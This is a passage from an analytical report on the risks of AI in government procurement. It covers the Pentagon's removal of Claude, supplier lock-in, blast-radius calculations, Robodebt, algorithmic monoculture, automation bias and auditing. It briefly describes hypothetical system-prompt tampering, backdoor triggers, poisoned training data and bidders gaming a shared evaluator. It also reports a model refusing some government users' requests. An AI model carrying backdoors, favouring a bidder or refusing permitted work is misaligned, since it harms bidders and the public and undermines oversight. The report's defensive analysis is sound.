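Civilian agencies could cut off access to Claude within hours because many of their staff reached it through a shared platform or website, which an administrator can block. But blocking a model does not provide another way to do its work. On 2 March the health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", after the government had ordered them to stop using Claude.

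At the Pentagon, Claude was also built into other companies' products on classified networks, including Palantir's Maven Smart System, which sorts and analyses intelligence. In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as substitutes. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by 10 September Michael was telling reporters that Maven had moved off Claude "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

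*美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean news article, relays the BBC's report of 5 October that the Pentagon had missed its end-of-August target because Claude was part of several systems. The BBC named Maven among the places where the military had used the model. It is unclear whether Maven itself was late. Michael's statement suggests that it was not, but he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to present the change as quick and painless. The Korean article puts the delay at about two months, although its dates imply about five weeks.

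The removal therefore took about seven months, roughly 34 days longer than the 180 allowed. The courts may have caused part of the delay. On 26 March the California court suspended the president's order and the designation it was reviewing, though it left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refused to suspend a second designation under a different law, calling the legal questions "novel and difficult". A manager deciding in May how urgently to replace Claude could have found support in these rulings for either waiting or moving quickly.

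A procurement authority has far fewer systems than the Pentagon and might finish the transition sooner. It would also have fewer engineers, and perhaps no suppliers competing to replace the old one. The Pentagon could keep using Claude during its transition, but an authority under an order like the one in June would have to do the same work with no model running.

### Why the two courts disagreed

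The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and a different court reviewed each designation. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in that case covers the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a national security system or "otherwise subvert" it, for example by adding harmful functions. Lin read the law as covering secret acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly and refused to change them.

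Lin also relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic could not alter Claude, switch it off or see what users typed once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. Each new version went through security tests first. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it could not trust the company. The memo behind the designation included a complaint about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids.

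The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found that the government had acted without giving Anthropic warning or a chance to respond, and that the Pentagon had not explained why milder measures would fail. Judge Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. She ruled for the government on a separation-of-powers claim and on claims against agencies that had taken no action or only temporary measures (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026).

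The other ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upheld the designation under the second law on 25 September by two votes to one. This law is worded more broadly, covering sabotage by "any person" instead of "an adversary" and including anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude that stop it doing certain tasks, and that these had blocked requests from government users more than once. A recent disagreement about a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The court rejected the free speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and not on the company's opinions about AI.

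The courts interpreted some of the same events differently. Lin wrote that an Anthropic executive had once questioned the use of Claude in an operation, and that Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. The D.C. Circuit treated the episode as evidence of real uncertainty. The government's briefs in California also cited a 2025 problem in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic promptly helped fix the problem.

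Both courts could be right about the technology, because a supplier can decide before delivery what a model will refuse and still have no control over it afterwards. An authority that uses an ordinary API can take little reassurance from the California court's findings, because the supplier then runs the model on its own or a partner's computers. In June, Anthropic switched off two models for all its customers within hours. The concern in the Washington ruling applies to almost any leading commercial model, because developers train them all to refuse some requests. A model might refuse to compare bids for tear gas, and the police would have to evaluate them another way.

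CCIA, a technology industry association that had supported Anthropic in the case, calls the Washington ruling troubling and says it makes contractors' position more uncertain (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the decision, although Congress's own words suggest it had other threats in mind.

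On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Unless it does, the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic remains lawful under the second statute.

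### Cheap to start, expensive to leave

Michael told reporters in September that the Pentagon's reliance on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of who was right in the dispute. An authority can easily make the same mistake when the first year costs almost nothing, because no official has to justify the expense. OpenAI and Google both made such offers to US agencies. Officials also can't tell from an introductory price what the second year will cost or how much work it would take to leave the supplier.

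Most of the work of changing models has little to do with the size of the supplier's bill. The hypothetical authority pays 10 cents to score a bid, or $500 a year for 5,000 bids. To change models, it would have to replay old cases, reword the system prompt, test the new model against hidden instructions, repeat the legal review and retrain its officials. Suppose this takes ten people six months and costs $250,000. If a rival still charged 10 cents, the supplier could raise its price to about $10 a bid, a hundred times the original, before switching would pay for itself within five years.

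Under an interface-only contract, the authority can send cases to the supplier's API and receive answers, but it never holds the model's weights, so it can't keep the model running if the supplier stops. If the authority has paid to train a special version on its past tenders, that version normally stays with the supplier too. The authority keeps its training examples and can use them to train another company's model, but it has to pay for the training and testing again. Suppliers' terms often forbid customers to use a model's answers to develop a competing one, so the authority should check whether it may train a replacement on the old model's scores.

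Language models are in some ways easier to replace than other government software. They take in ordinary text, and several suppliers accept requests in nearly the same format, so switching may require only a small technical change. Vincent quotes Michael as saying that military users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Michael was defending his own decision, but a replacement could plausibly do the work equally well. The authority still has to show that it does, which takes longer than making the technical change.

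Before signing, the authority can ask for terms that reduce these problems. The contract could require the supplier to give a year's notice before retiring a model, and to keep the old version available until every tender that began with it is finished. It could also cap the price after the introductory period, list prohibited uses, and give the authority a copy of all its prompts, logs and training examples. These terms would help with retirements and some disputes, but they would not have kept Fable 5 running in June, because a supplier has to obey its government whatever it has promised its customers. To keep working when a government withdraws a model, the authority needs a fallback that does not depend on the same supplier.

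## How one compromise spreads across budgets and contracts

A supplier that withdraws a model delays decisions but doesn't make them wrong. A tampered model keeps working, so the authority goes on signing contracts and paying claims based on its output until somebody intervenes. The damage depends largely on how many decisions go through the same system.

### Calculating a blast radius

Security engineers call the reach of a single compromise its blast radius. For an authority, this means the decisions, contracts and sums that one compromise can affect. A simple formula puts a figure on it:

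blast radius = decisions reached × average value × share altered before detection

Suppose an insider at the invented authority edits the system prompt to favour one builder, and a colleague discovers the edit after 21 working days. In that time, the system awards 84 of the year's 1,000 tenders. The builder enters 25 of those, and the edit changes the winner in ten. Those ten tenders are 1% of the year's total, and at €2 million each, the blast radius is €20 million.

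This is far less than the €168 million the authority awarded in those 21 days. The authority's loss is even smaller, because the builder still does the work. If each contract costs €150,000 more than the bid that would have won without tampering, as in the boiler tender with the edited certificate rule, the authority overpays by €1.5 million.

A narrow attack can do more damage than a broad one if it lasts longer. A company that knows the trigger for a backdoor might win only five extra tenders a year, but over six years that would add up to 30, worth €60 million.

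### Forty offices or one system

Suppose forty separate offices each awarded €50 million of contracts a year before the authority bought its system. Suppose also that each office had a 2% chance of being compromised in any year, and that the single system has the same chance. For simplicity, a whole year's spending counts as exposed, however much of it the attacker would alter.

Forty offices: 40 × 2% × €50 million = €40 million a year

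One system: 1 × 2% × €2 billion = €40 million a year

The expected exposure is the same, but it is spread very differently across years. The chance that all forty offices get through a year safely is 0.98 to the 40th power, or about 45%, so at least one office has an incident in about 55% of years.

| Spending exposed in a year | Chance with forty offices | Chance with one system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 98% |
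| €50 million | 36% | 0% |
| €100 million | 14% | 0% |
| €150 million or more, but not everything | 5% | 0% |
| €2 billion | Practically zero | 2% |

Over ten years, the forty offices would have about eight incidents between them. The single system would have an 18% chance of at least one incident, which would expose everything.

Two risks that affect the same number of awards on average can differ in how hard they are to recover from. If one of 40 separate offices discovers a compromise, it has about 25 awards to re-examine and can borrow staff from the other 39. At a week per award, the work would take one official 25 weeks. If all 40 offices use the same compromised system, re-examining their 1,000 awards would take one official about 20 years, and no unaffected office could help.

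The forty offices have this advantage only if their failures are independent. If they all rent the same model, a poisoned update reaches all of them. Suppose half of each office's 2% risk comes from that shared supplier and half from its own staff and passwords. The expected exposure is still about €40 million, but even with forty sets of administrators, the authority now has a 1% chance each year of exposing the full €2 billion, half the risk with a single system.

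### What a larger prize does to attackers

An attack is worth attempting when the chance of success multiplied by the gain is greater than the cost. Suppose a criminal group can turn 1% of the spending it reaches into profit. Compromising one office would earn the group €500,000 a year, while compromising the single system would earn it €20 million, forty times as much.

If an attack costs €300,000 and works one time in five, attacking an office brings in €100,000 on average, so the attacker loses money. The same attack on the single system brings in an average of €4 million. To make that attack unprofitable, the authority would have to reduce the chance of success from 20% to below 1.5%, or raise the attacker's cost above €4 million.

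Not every attacker could make full use of control over a whole country's tenders. A heating company can install only so many boilers, and a builder that suddenly won a third of all public contracts would attract attention. According to figures Rama gave in the speech printed by the Media and Information Agency, small and medium-sized companies win 93% of public contracts in Albania. Few of them could use that much control, but a group with many front companies could use much more of it. Prosecutors say the group they accuse of rigging AKSHI's tenders influenced 19 of them, worth up to €59 million, only slightly more than one of the forty offices spends in a year. A foreign state may want to read every bid or stop every award, and either ability is also more useful when one system handles them all.

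Centralising also helps bidders who game the scoring without breaking into the system. If forty offices use forty different evaluators, wording that raises a bid's score in one office may not raise it in the next. If they all use one AI model, a company that finds a phrase that adds three points can use it in every tender. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, discuss a mathematical model of this behaviour. In that model, a trick raises a candidate's score on one measure by a lot, while real improvement raises the score on every measure by a little, so tricks help most when there is only one measure. They add that having many evaluators doesn't remove the temptation, because a candidate can concentrate on gaming one of them.

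### The case for a single system

The comparison so far has assumed that one system is as easy to compromise as one office. Supporters of centralisation can fairly object that the system should be much harder to compromise.

A bidder can bribe officials in any of the forty offices. EUISS notes that in Albania, one in four users of public services admitted paying a bribe in the previous 12 months. Most of these were presumably small payments for a permit or an appointment, not for a rigged tender, but they suggest that 2% may be far too low for an office that awards €50 million of contracts a year. If the true figure is 10%, the forty offices have an expected exposure of €200 million a year, and replacing them with one system at 2% reduces it by four fifths.

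Using a single system can also improve protection. If forty offices each employ one security specialist, nobody is watching at night or during holidays. The same forty people in one team could keep about eight on duty at all hours, and some of them could specialise in prompts, credentials or payments.

Fraud may also be easier to detect when all the records are in one place. The single system makes 84 awards in 21 working days, while an office makes about two. If an edited prompt gave one builder ten extra contracts in a month, an analyst with all the records might notice. But if the builder used bribes to win one contract at each of ten offices, each office would see only one win. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination may be easier to detect and correct when every outcome follows directly from one algorithm's ranking.

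Rama's case for Albania's new purchasing body rests on specialised staff, advice from the United Nations' procurement service and a record of earlier reform. He said that procedures without open competition had fallen from 31% of the total in 2012 to 2.4% last year. He was presenting his own government's results, and the fall came before the new system existed. It shows that reform can work, but it is little evidence of whether one AI evaluator would improve on those results. If the existing offices have already become more honest, there is less to gain from centralising.

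If good protection reduces the single system's yearly risk from 2% to 0.5%, though, its expected exposure falls to 0.5% × €2 billion = €10 million, a quarter of the figure for the forty offices. On average, the system would fail once in 200 years instead of once in 50. This is a strong argument for centralising, but the worst case is still €2 billion.

The 0.5% annual risk is also very hard to verify. A system with that risk has a 95% chance of going ten years without a compromise, but a system with a 2% annual risk still has an 82% chance, so ten years without a compromise hardly helps to tell them apart. Forty offices produce 400 office-years in the same decade, which is enough for a reasonable estimate, provided somebody discovers the incidents.

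A more valuable target also attracts more attacks, which can cancel the benefit of better defences. If those defences reduce each attempt's chance of success to 0.5%, but attackers make four serious attempts a year instead of one, the yearly risk is back to about 2%.

An authority can get much of the benefit without running everything through one installation. It could run five separate installations, each handling €400 million a year with its own prompt, credentials and administrators, and have one well-funded team guard them all. At a 0.5% risk each, the expected exposure is still €10 million, but a corrupt administrator can reach only €400 million. Separate installations would not protect against a fault in the weights if all five ran the same model.

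### Damage that continues after the repair

An administrator can restore the correct system prompt in a minute, but decisions made under the edited prompt remain in force. If the edit led the system to award ten building contracts to the wrong company in March, and each includes three years of maintenance, the treasury will keep paying that company long after the prompt is restored. Cancelling the contracts may mean compensating the company, which may have already ordered materials and may have known nothing about the edit. The company can also cite the ten projects as experience in later tenders, and an honest evaluator would count them in its favour.

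Budgets carry an error forward because officials usually start from last year's figure. Suppose someone tampers with a model that assesses ministries' budget requests, and one ministry gets €10 million more than it should. If its budget then grows by 2% a year, the ministry receives about €52 million too much over five years. Only the first year's decision involved tampering, so the other four would pass an audit that checked whether officials had applied the growth rate correctly.

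The tampering can also spread to the next model. Many authorities will want to train future versions on past decisions, including those the old version made. The favoured builder in the example entered 25 tenders in 21 working days, so a year with the edited prompt would produce about 300 inflated scores. The attack on the T5 model needed only 100 altered examples, so a model trained on these scores might keep favouring the builder even after the authority had restored the prompt.

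To avoid this, the authority should record which prompt and model version produced each decision, so that it can leave the affected ones out of later training. It also needs to keep the original bids, because it can't correct a wrong score from the score alone.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how far one automated rule can reach. It was an unlawful government policy rather than an attack, and the system worked as its designers intended. It did not use AI. Elea Wurth of the consultancy Deloitte, who studied the technology for the official inquiry, found a "relatively basic" automation system that could not learn from its mistakes, according to InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a ‘red flag’ for watchdog* (2023).

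The scheme was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The law based a person's benefit on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for a longer period, up to a year, so the system divided that total evenly across the fortnights. For example, a student might earn A$13,000 in 13 fortnights of full-time work, then spend 13 fortnights on benefits with no income. Averaging gives A$500 for every fortnight of the year. Even though the student had truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, the system could calculate an overpayment. The student would then have to disprove the debt or repay it.

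The Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), compares the automated scheme with earlier reviews by officers, who checked about 20,000 files a year. They chose the files most likely to involve an overpayment and contacted the recipient or employer when the figures disagreed. From September 2016 the automated system sent out about 20,000 notices a week. If a hundred officers had shared the earlier work, one who misunderstood the law would have affected about 200 people a year, whereas the automated rule applied the same error to everyone.

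The designers also removed most of the human contact that might have exposed the error. They left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Trials in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of recipients got in touch. When someone didn't respond, often because the letter had gone to an old address, the system used the average.

According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy.

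The fault continued for years after it was detected. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, and by January 2017 newspapers were widely reporting false debts. The online system had by then raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, so most of the eventual 433,000 were probably still to come. According to the Australian Senate, one of its committees recommended a pause in June 2017, but the government continued until November 2019. An authority calculating a blast radius should therefore count the time until someone with the power to stop the system does so, which may be years after the first warning.

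Repairing the damage has taken even longer. In June 2026 a court approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so much of it may be money the government was never owed. The same article reports that people went hungry and some died by suicide because of the scheme. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* describes another planned law to stop victims losing part of their compensation to tax or income tests.

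The uniform error did make one part of the repair easier. The same rule had produced all the averaged debts, so the court could declare them invalid together instead of hearing 433,000 separate cases. If forty offices had each made different mistakes, each office would have needed its own investigation.

Robodebt's victims received a demand for money, and many of them knew it was wrong. A company that loses a tender because its quality score fell from 80 to 77 has much less reason to suspect an error. An attacker who changed one rule in a procurement system could therefore go unnoticed for longer than Robodebt did, with a similar reach.

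Software can keep applying an old rule after the law changes. In April 2022, Australia began requiring officials to consider individual circumstances before reducing or cancelling certain job seekers' benefits. An official audit found that the automated system still cancelled benefits as soon as an official recorded a failure to comply, according to the Australian Computer Society.

### When the same people lose every time

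A single system can also do widespread harm by being wrong about the same people every time, even without an attacker or an unlawful rule. When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that sharing an algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even when nothing goes wrong. In its model, two firms each hire one candidate, using either their own ranking or a more accurate shared one. Each firm does better with the shared ranking, whatever the other does. Yet the two hires can be worse on average than if both firms had used their own rankings, because two independent rankings contain more information than one ranking used twice.

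The best evidence from real decisions comes from recruitment. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers, all of which used algorithms from the company pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability, and a model for each job either recommended them or did not. Employers were unlikely to consider anyone the model did not recommend.

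Among people who applied for ten jobs, the models rejected 4% for all ten. If the ten decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the models would have rejected about one person in 6,000 for all ten. This comparison is rough because some jobs were harder to get than others, but after allowing for that, the researchers still found significantly more people with no recommendations than chance would produce.

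They also looked at an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants rejected by every company matched what independent decisions would produce. However, the experimenters had made the applications about equally attractive. Real applicants differ in ability, and a weak one may be rejected everywhere even if each employer judges independently. Some of the 4% may therefore reflect real differences between people rather than a shared error.

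The pymetrics models were mostly different, but they all used the same record of a person's game play, which applicants could replace only after 330 days. Albania's planned virtual file for each business could have a similar effect. If one of its 40 registers wrongly listed an unpaid tax bill, the error would appear in every tender the company entered until someone corrected it.

Bommasani and colleagues simulated people who applied for more jobs of the kinds that similar applicants sought. Applying more widely helped, but a person needed 25 applications to have less than a 0.1% chance of being rejected by every model. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

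Separate public bodies can end up relying on the same supplier without planning to. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out that few organisations have the resources to build their own systems, so they buy from the same suppliers. According to Bommasani and colleagues, eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used hiring algorithms from one company, HireVue, in 2023. Even copies trained separately may not be independent. In tests on standard datasets, *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that sharing training data reliably made different systems fail the same people. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups, so an authority that compares only average results for large and small companies, or for men and women, could miss it.

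Hedden and Raghavan think critics have exaggerated the danger of exclusion. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will go without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. A shared ranking may spread the jobs more predictably, because once the first employer has hired the top candidate, the next one hires the runner-up. They accept that several independent algorithms can be more accurate than one, but suggest combining them into a single averaged score. Averaging would help an authority only if the models did not all make the same mistakes, and Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether it is practical.

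Their argument about numbers applies only partly to public contracts. A thousand tenders produce a thousand winning bids under any system, but a company that wins one can usually bid for the next, whereas a candidate who takes a job stops applying. A builder that the model slightly overrates could keep winning until it ran out of workers, while an equally good rival came second each time.

The argument fits benefits even less well. Everyone who meets the conditions is entitled to the money, so wrongly refusing one family does not give the benefit to another. A rejected job applicant can try an employer that uses different software, but a family wrongly refused emergency aid has no other government to apply to. If the family applies again next month with the same documents, the same model will probably refuse it again.

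## Human sign-off, audit and reversing bad decisions

Albania's government says humans will still make the decisions when AI evaluates bids. An official at the invented authority signs every award. A signature protects bidders only if the official would notice a wrong score and refuse to sign. If a wrong award gets through, somebody has to find it later and work out how much of it the authority can still undo.

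### What has happened before the official opens the file

EUISS argues that relying on information shaped by AI is not neutral, because Diella will sort, prioritise and frame the material people use to make decisions. This will involve countless "micro-decisions" that no politician directly oversees, and the institute asks how far anyone could trace them.

In the boiler tender, the model scores five bids on eight criteria, which makes 40 judgements. It also chooses which strengths to mention in its reasons, and it may reduce an excluded bid to a single line. The official then signs once. Over a year, the authority's model makes 40,000 such judgements and its officials sign 1,000 times.

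EUISS still wants human sign-off for high-risk uses such as procurement. How useful that sign-off is depends on how well people review a model's output, which researchers have begun to measure.

### How often reviewers catch wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. The strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

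In the experiment closest to benefits work, run in Los Angeles, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (*LLMs in social services*, 2026) gave 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food aid. Some worked alone, while others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers controlled how many suggestions were wrong. Caseworkers got 49% right alone and 76% with a nearly perfect chatbot. On the easier questions, those working alone got 75% right, but those shown a wrong suggestion got only about 30%. Caseworkers also could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. However, the 30% figure comes from only four questions, and these caseworkers advise claimants rather than decide claims.

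In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked debt cases in which the defendant had usually not responded. Students with an AI tool that cited the passages behind each recommendation were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster than students without it. They caught most of the tool's mistakes, but accepted some that students working alone would have avoided.

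The students had ten minutes per case, while staff at the Los Angeles court that supplied the files have about four. In a random sample of 92 requests for judgment, the court had rejected none, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether. So people can approve nearly everything even without an AI recommendation. If one official signs all four of the invented authority's daily awards and does nothing else, they have 24 minutes for each of the 20 bids.

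Professional training does not fully prevent people from following bad AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. They scored 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% when half the recommendations contained errors. In a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased.

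Some evidence also suggests that laboratory studies exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The effect was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks that matched their real work. Procurement officials might therefore do better than the Los Angeles caseworkers. Human decisions are also a poor standard of comparison. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) cites an estimate that 44% of refusals of US food aid are incorrect.

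Most of these tasks had a right answer, unlike quality scoring. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested something more like bid evaluation. Twelve experts rated teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, then saw an AI's scores, 26 of which the researchers had falsified by at least two points. The experts objected to 44% of the false scores and 10% of the sound ones. They caught only 29% of the errors of exactly two points, which is half the length of the scale and equivalent to 50 points on the boiler tender's 100-point scale. Company A needs a change of fewer than three points, which an official reading the file seems unlikely to notice.

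### Three forms of review

The official can approve the AI's score, or score the bid before seeing the AI's score. A separate team can also re-evaluate some tenders from the beginning. The hours in this table are assumptions for the invented authority.

| Form of review | Work each year | What it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the AI's score, half an hour per award | 500 hours | Glaring errors | The official starts from the AI's number |
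| Score the two leading bids first, an hour each | 2,000 hours | Large disagreements | Misses a good bid that the system excluded |
| Re-evaluate 50 random tenders in full, 40 hours each | 2,000 hours | Errors at any stage, including the specification | Leaves 950 tenders unexamined |

Having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's advice seems to reduce automation bias but does not remove it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), people identified a military target, then saw advice and could change their answer. Cadets at the US military academy at West Point followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials, and members of the public in 9.0%. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. They gave up a correct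 estimate for a wrong one about 7% of the time. The AI's estimate influenced their final answer almost as much as their own first estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure.

The pathology experts' 7% is far lower than the losses among the caseworkers, who saw the advice before they answered, but the two groups also did different tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) offers a better comparison because it tested people both with and without access to the model's answers. Seeing the model's two most likely answers helped people when the model was right but gave no meaningful benefit when it was wrong. This difference did not appear among people who answered parts of the question without seeing the model's answers.

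The authority should therefore record the official's score before revealing the AI's, and send the bid to a second official if the two scores differ widely. It should also show the official any excluded bids. Otherwise, nobody would have read Company B's bid after the edit to the certificate rule.

Even so, a human score is too imprecise to expose a small manipulation. Before they saw the AI's scores, the experts in Dong and colleagues' study typically differed from the group's average by about one point, a quarter of the scale. If officials vary as much, a human score of 70 would not show that an AI score of 73 had been tampered with. To detect such a small change, the authority has to compare the AI's score with the score that the approved model and prompt give the same bid.

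### How many tenders to audit

Suppose that somebody has tampered with 10 of the year's 1,000 tenders, and that auditors re-evaluate 50 chosen at random. Each altered tender has a 95% chance of escaping selection, so the chance that all ten escape is about

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

The auditors therefore have about a 40% chance of picking at least one. To raise this to 95%, they would need to audit about 260 tenders. At a week per tender, one official can do 50 audits in a year, so 260 would take five officials.

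This assumes that auditors recognise tampering whenever they see it. If they recognise it only half the time, 50 audits have a 22% chance of finding any, and the authority would need about 520 audits to raise that chance to 95%. But one discovery is usually enough to start a wider investigation, since the stored records show which other tenders used the same altered prompt.

Auditors can also make a contract's chance of selection proportional to its value. With 50 audits and €2 billion of spending, a €2 million contract keeps its 5% chance and a €10 million contract has a 25% chance.

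| Value of each of the ten altered contracts | Chance of picking at least one: 50 random audits | 50 audits weighted by value |
|---|---|---|
| €500,000 | 40% | 12% |
| €2 million | 40% | 40% |
| €10 million | 40% | 94% |

Weighting audits toward larger contracts protects more of the money, but it makes small contracts safer to rig. Auditing every contract above €5 million and no others would be worse, because an insider could avoid audits by keeping contracts below the limit.

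Auditors might instead start with anomalies, such as a firm that suddenly wins more often or a score that changes when the system reruns the bid. Suppose software flags 100 tenders, including six of the ten altered ones. Auditors who examine 50 of the flagged tenders have a 99% chance of finding at least one altered tender. But an insider who knows how the software flags tenders may avoid every flag, in which case the auditors would find none of the altered ones.

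Splitting the audits is a reasonable compromise. Auditing 25 flagged tenders and 25 chosen at random from the rest gives about an 85% chance of detection if the flags work as well as assumed, and 25% if the insider evades them all. As with replay tests, somebody outside the agency should choose the random cases, and only after the awards.

### What the authority has to record

An audit a year later depends on what the software saved at the time.

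| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The bidder's original file and the text extracted from it | Whether the bid hid anything, and whether the model received all of it |
| The registers' answers on that day | Whether an error that somebody has since corrected excluded the company |
| The full request, including the system prompt | Whether the instructions matched the published criteria |
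| The model version and its settings | Whether a rerun is a fair comparison |
| The model's complete answer | Whether the score on file is the one the model gave |
| The official's own score, edits and reasons, with times | Whether the official evaluated the bid or only approved it |

Authorities are most likely to neglect the official's part of the record. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, points out that a record containing only "accept" or "reject" doesn't show whether the reviewer actually reviewed the recommendation. An official who approves 250 awards in a row may have received 250 good recommendations or may have stopped reading them.

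The authority could use Dong and colleagues' method to test how often an official objects to false scores. It might slip 40 practice files with false scores into the official's work each year and count the objections. The software would have to withdraw these files before they affected a real company.

### A signed record that keeps the model secret

Stored records prove little if an administrator can rewrite them, but publishing the model and its scoring rules would help bidders rehearse. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a way to let outsiders check an evaluation without seeing either. The design is for research grants, but it would work in much the same way for bids:

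1. Software hashes the applicant's original file, removes invisible content, hashes the cleaned text and lists anything suspicious.
2. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the machine's administrators cannot read it. The processor hashes the weights, scoring rules, prompt and software loaded there and signs the result. This step is called remote attestation.
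3. An independent verifier compares the signed result with a public list of approved hashes, which the agency published when it adopted the system.
4. The model evaluates the cleaned text. Before the answer leaves the protected area, the software there signs a record containing the answer, the hashes and a timestamp.
5. The record goes into a log in which any later deletion or change is detectable.

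An appeal board can use this record to check that the system used the approved model and prompt, that it evaluated the file the company submitted, and that nobody altered the answer afterwards. The board would discover the edit to the certificate rule because the prompt's hash would no longer match the list.

Bicakci cautions that attestation does not show that the evaluation was fair or correct. Like any hash check, it cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the weights when the agency approved them, or criteria written to fit one manufacturer. The cleaning step may miss a new way of hiding text, and a state that knows the processor in detail might be able to forge its signature.

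Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep the list of approved hashes, since an agency that controls the list can approve its own altered prompt. Because a model's answers vary, an administrator could also run a favoured bid ten times and log only the best result. The protected software should therefore number every run.

The proposal is an untested design. Bicakci gives no measured cost and expects some loss of speed. An authority that rents a model would need a supplier willing to run it this way, though Microsoft already offers a similar service on Azure.

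### Bidders who suspect undisclosed AI

A losing bidder can also uncover a bad decision if it can see how the authority reached it. American companies challenge awards through bid protests, either at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government, or in the Court of Federal Claims. National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) explains that undisclosed AI use gives them several familiar grounds for protest. A model may misstate what a bid says or apply criteria that were not in the tender, and evaluators may be unable to explain a conclusion they did not reach themselves.

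It is difficult to prove that an agency has used AI instead of human evaluators. Salient CRGT alleged that a Defense Department agency had done so, but the GAO treated the allegation as abandoned and dismissed it in January 2026. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* (2026) suggests that the company lacked the information to support its claim. The law firm also quotes a tender notice stating that an AI tool would take a first look at bids, but that "any generated report data is not saved".

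A larger case began in August 2026, when the contractor Trax sued over a $450 million Army award. In its complaint, Trax calls the basis of the decision "a classic AI hallucination", according to *Evaluating contract bids with AI?* (Smalley, 2026). Smalley works for a company that sells AI to the military. Trax argues that removing one weakness from the evaluation might have changed the result, because the winner's price was $29.4 million higher (Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award*, 2026). The Army declined to comment, and the allegation remains unproven.

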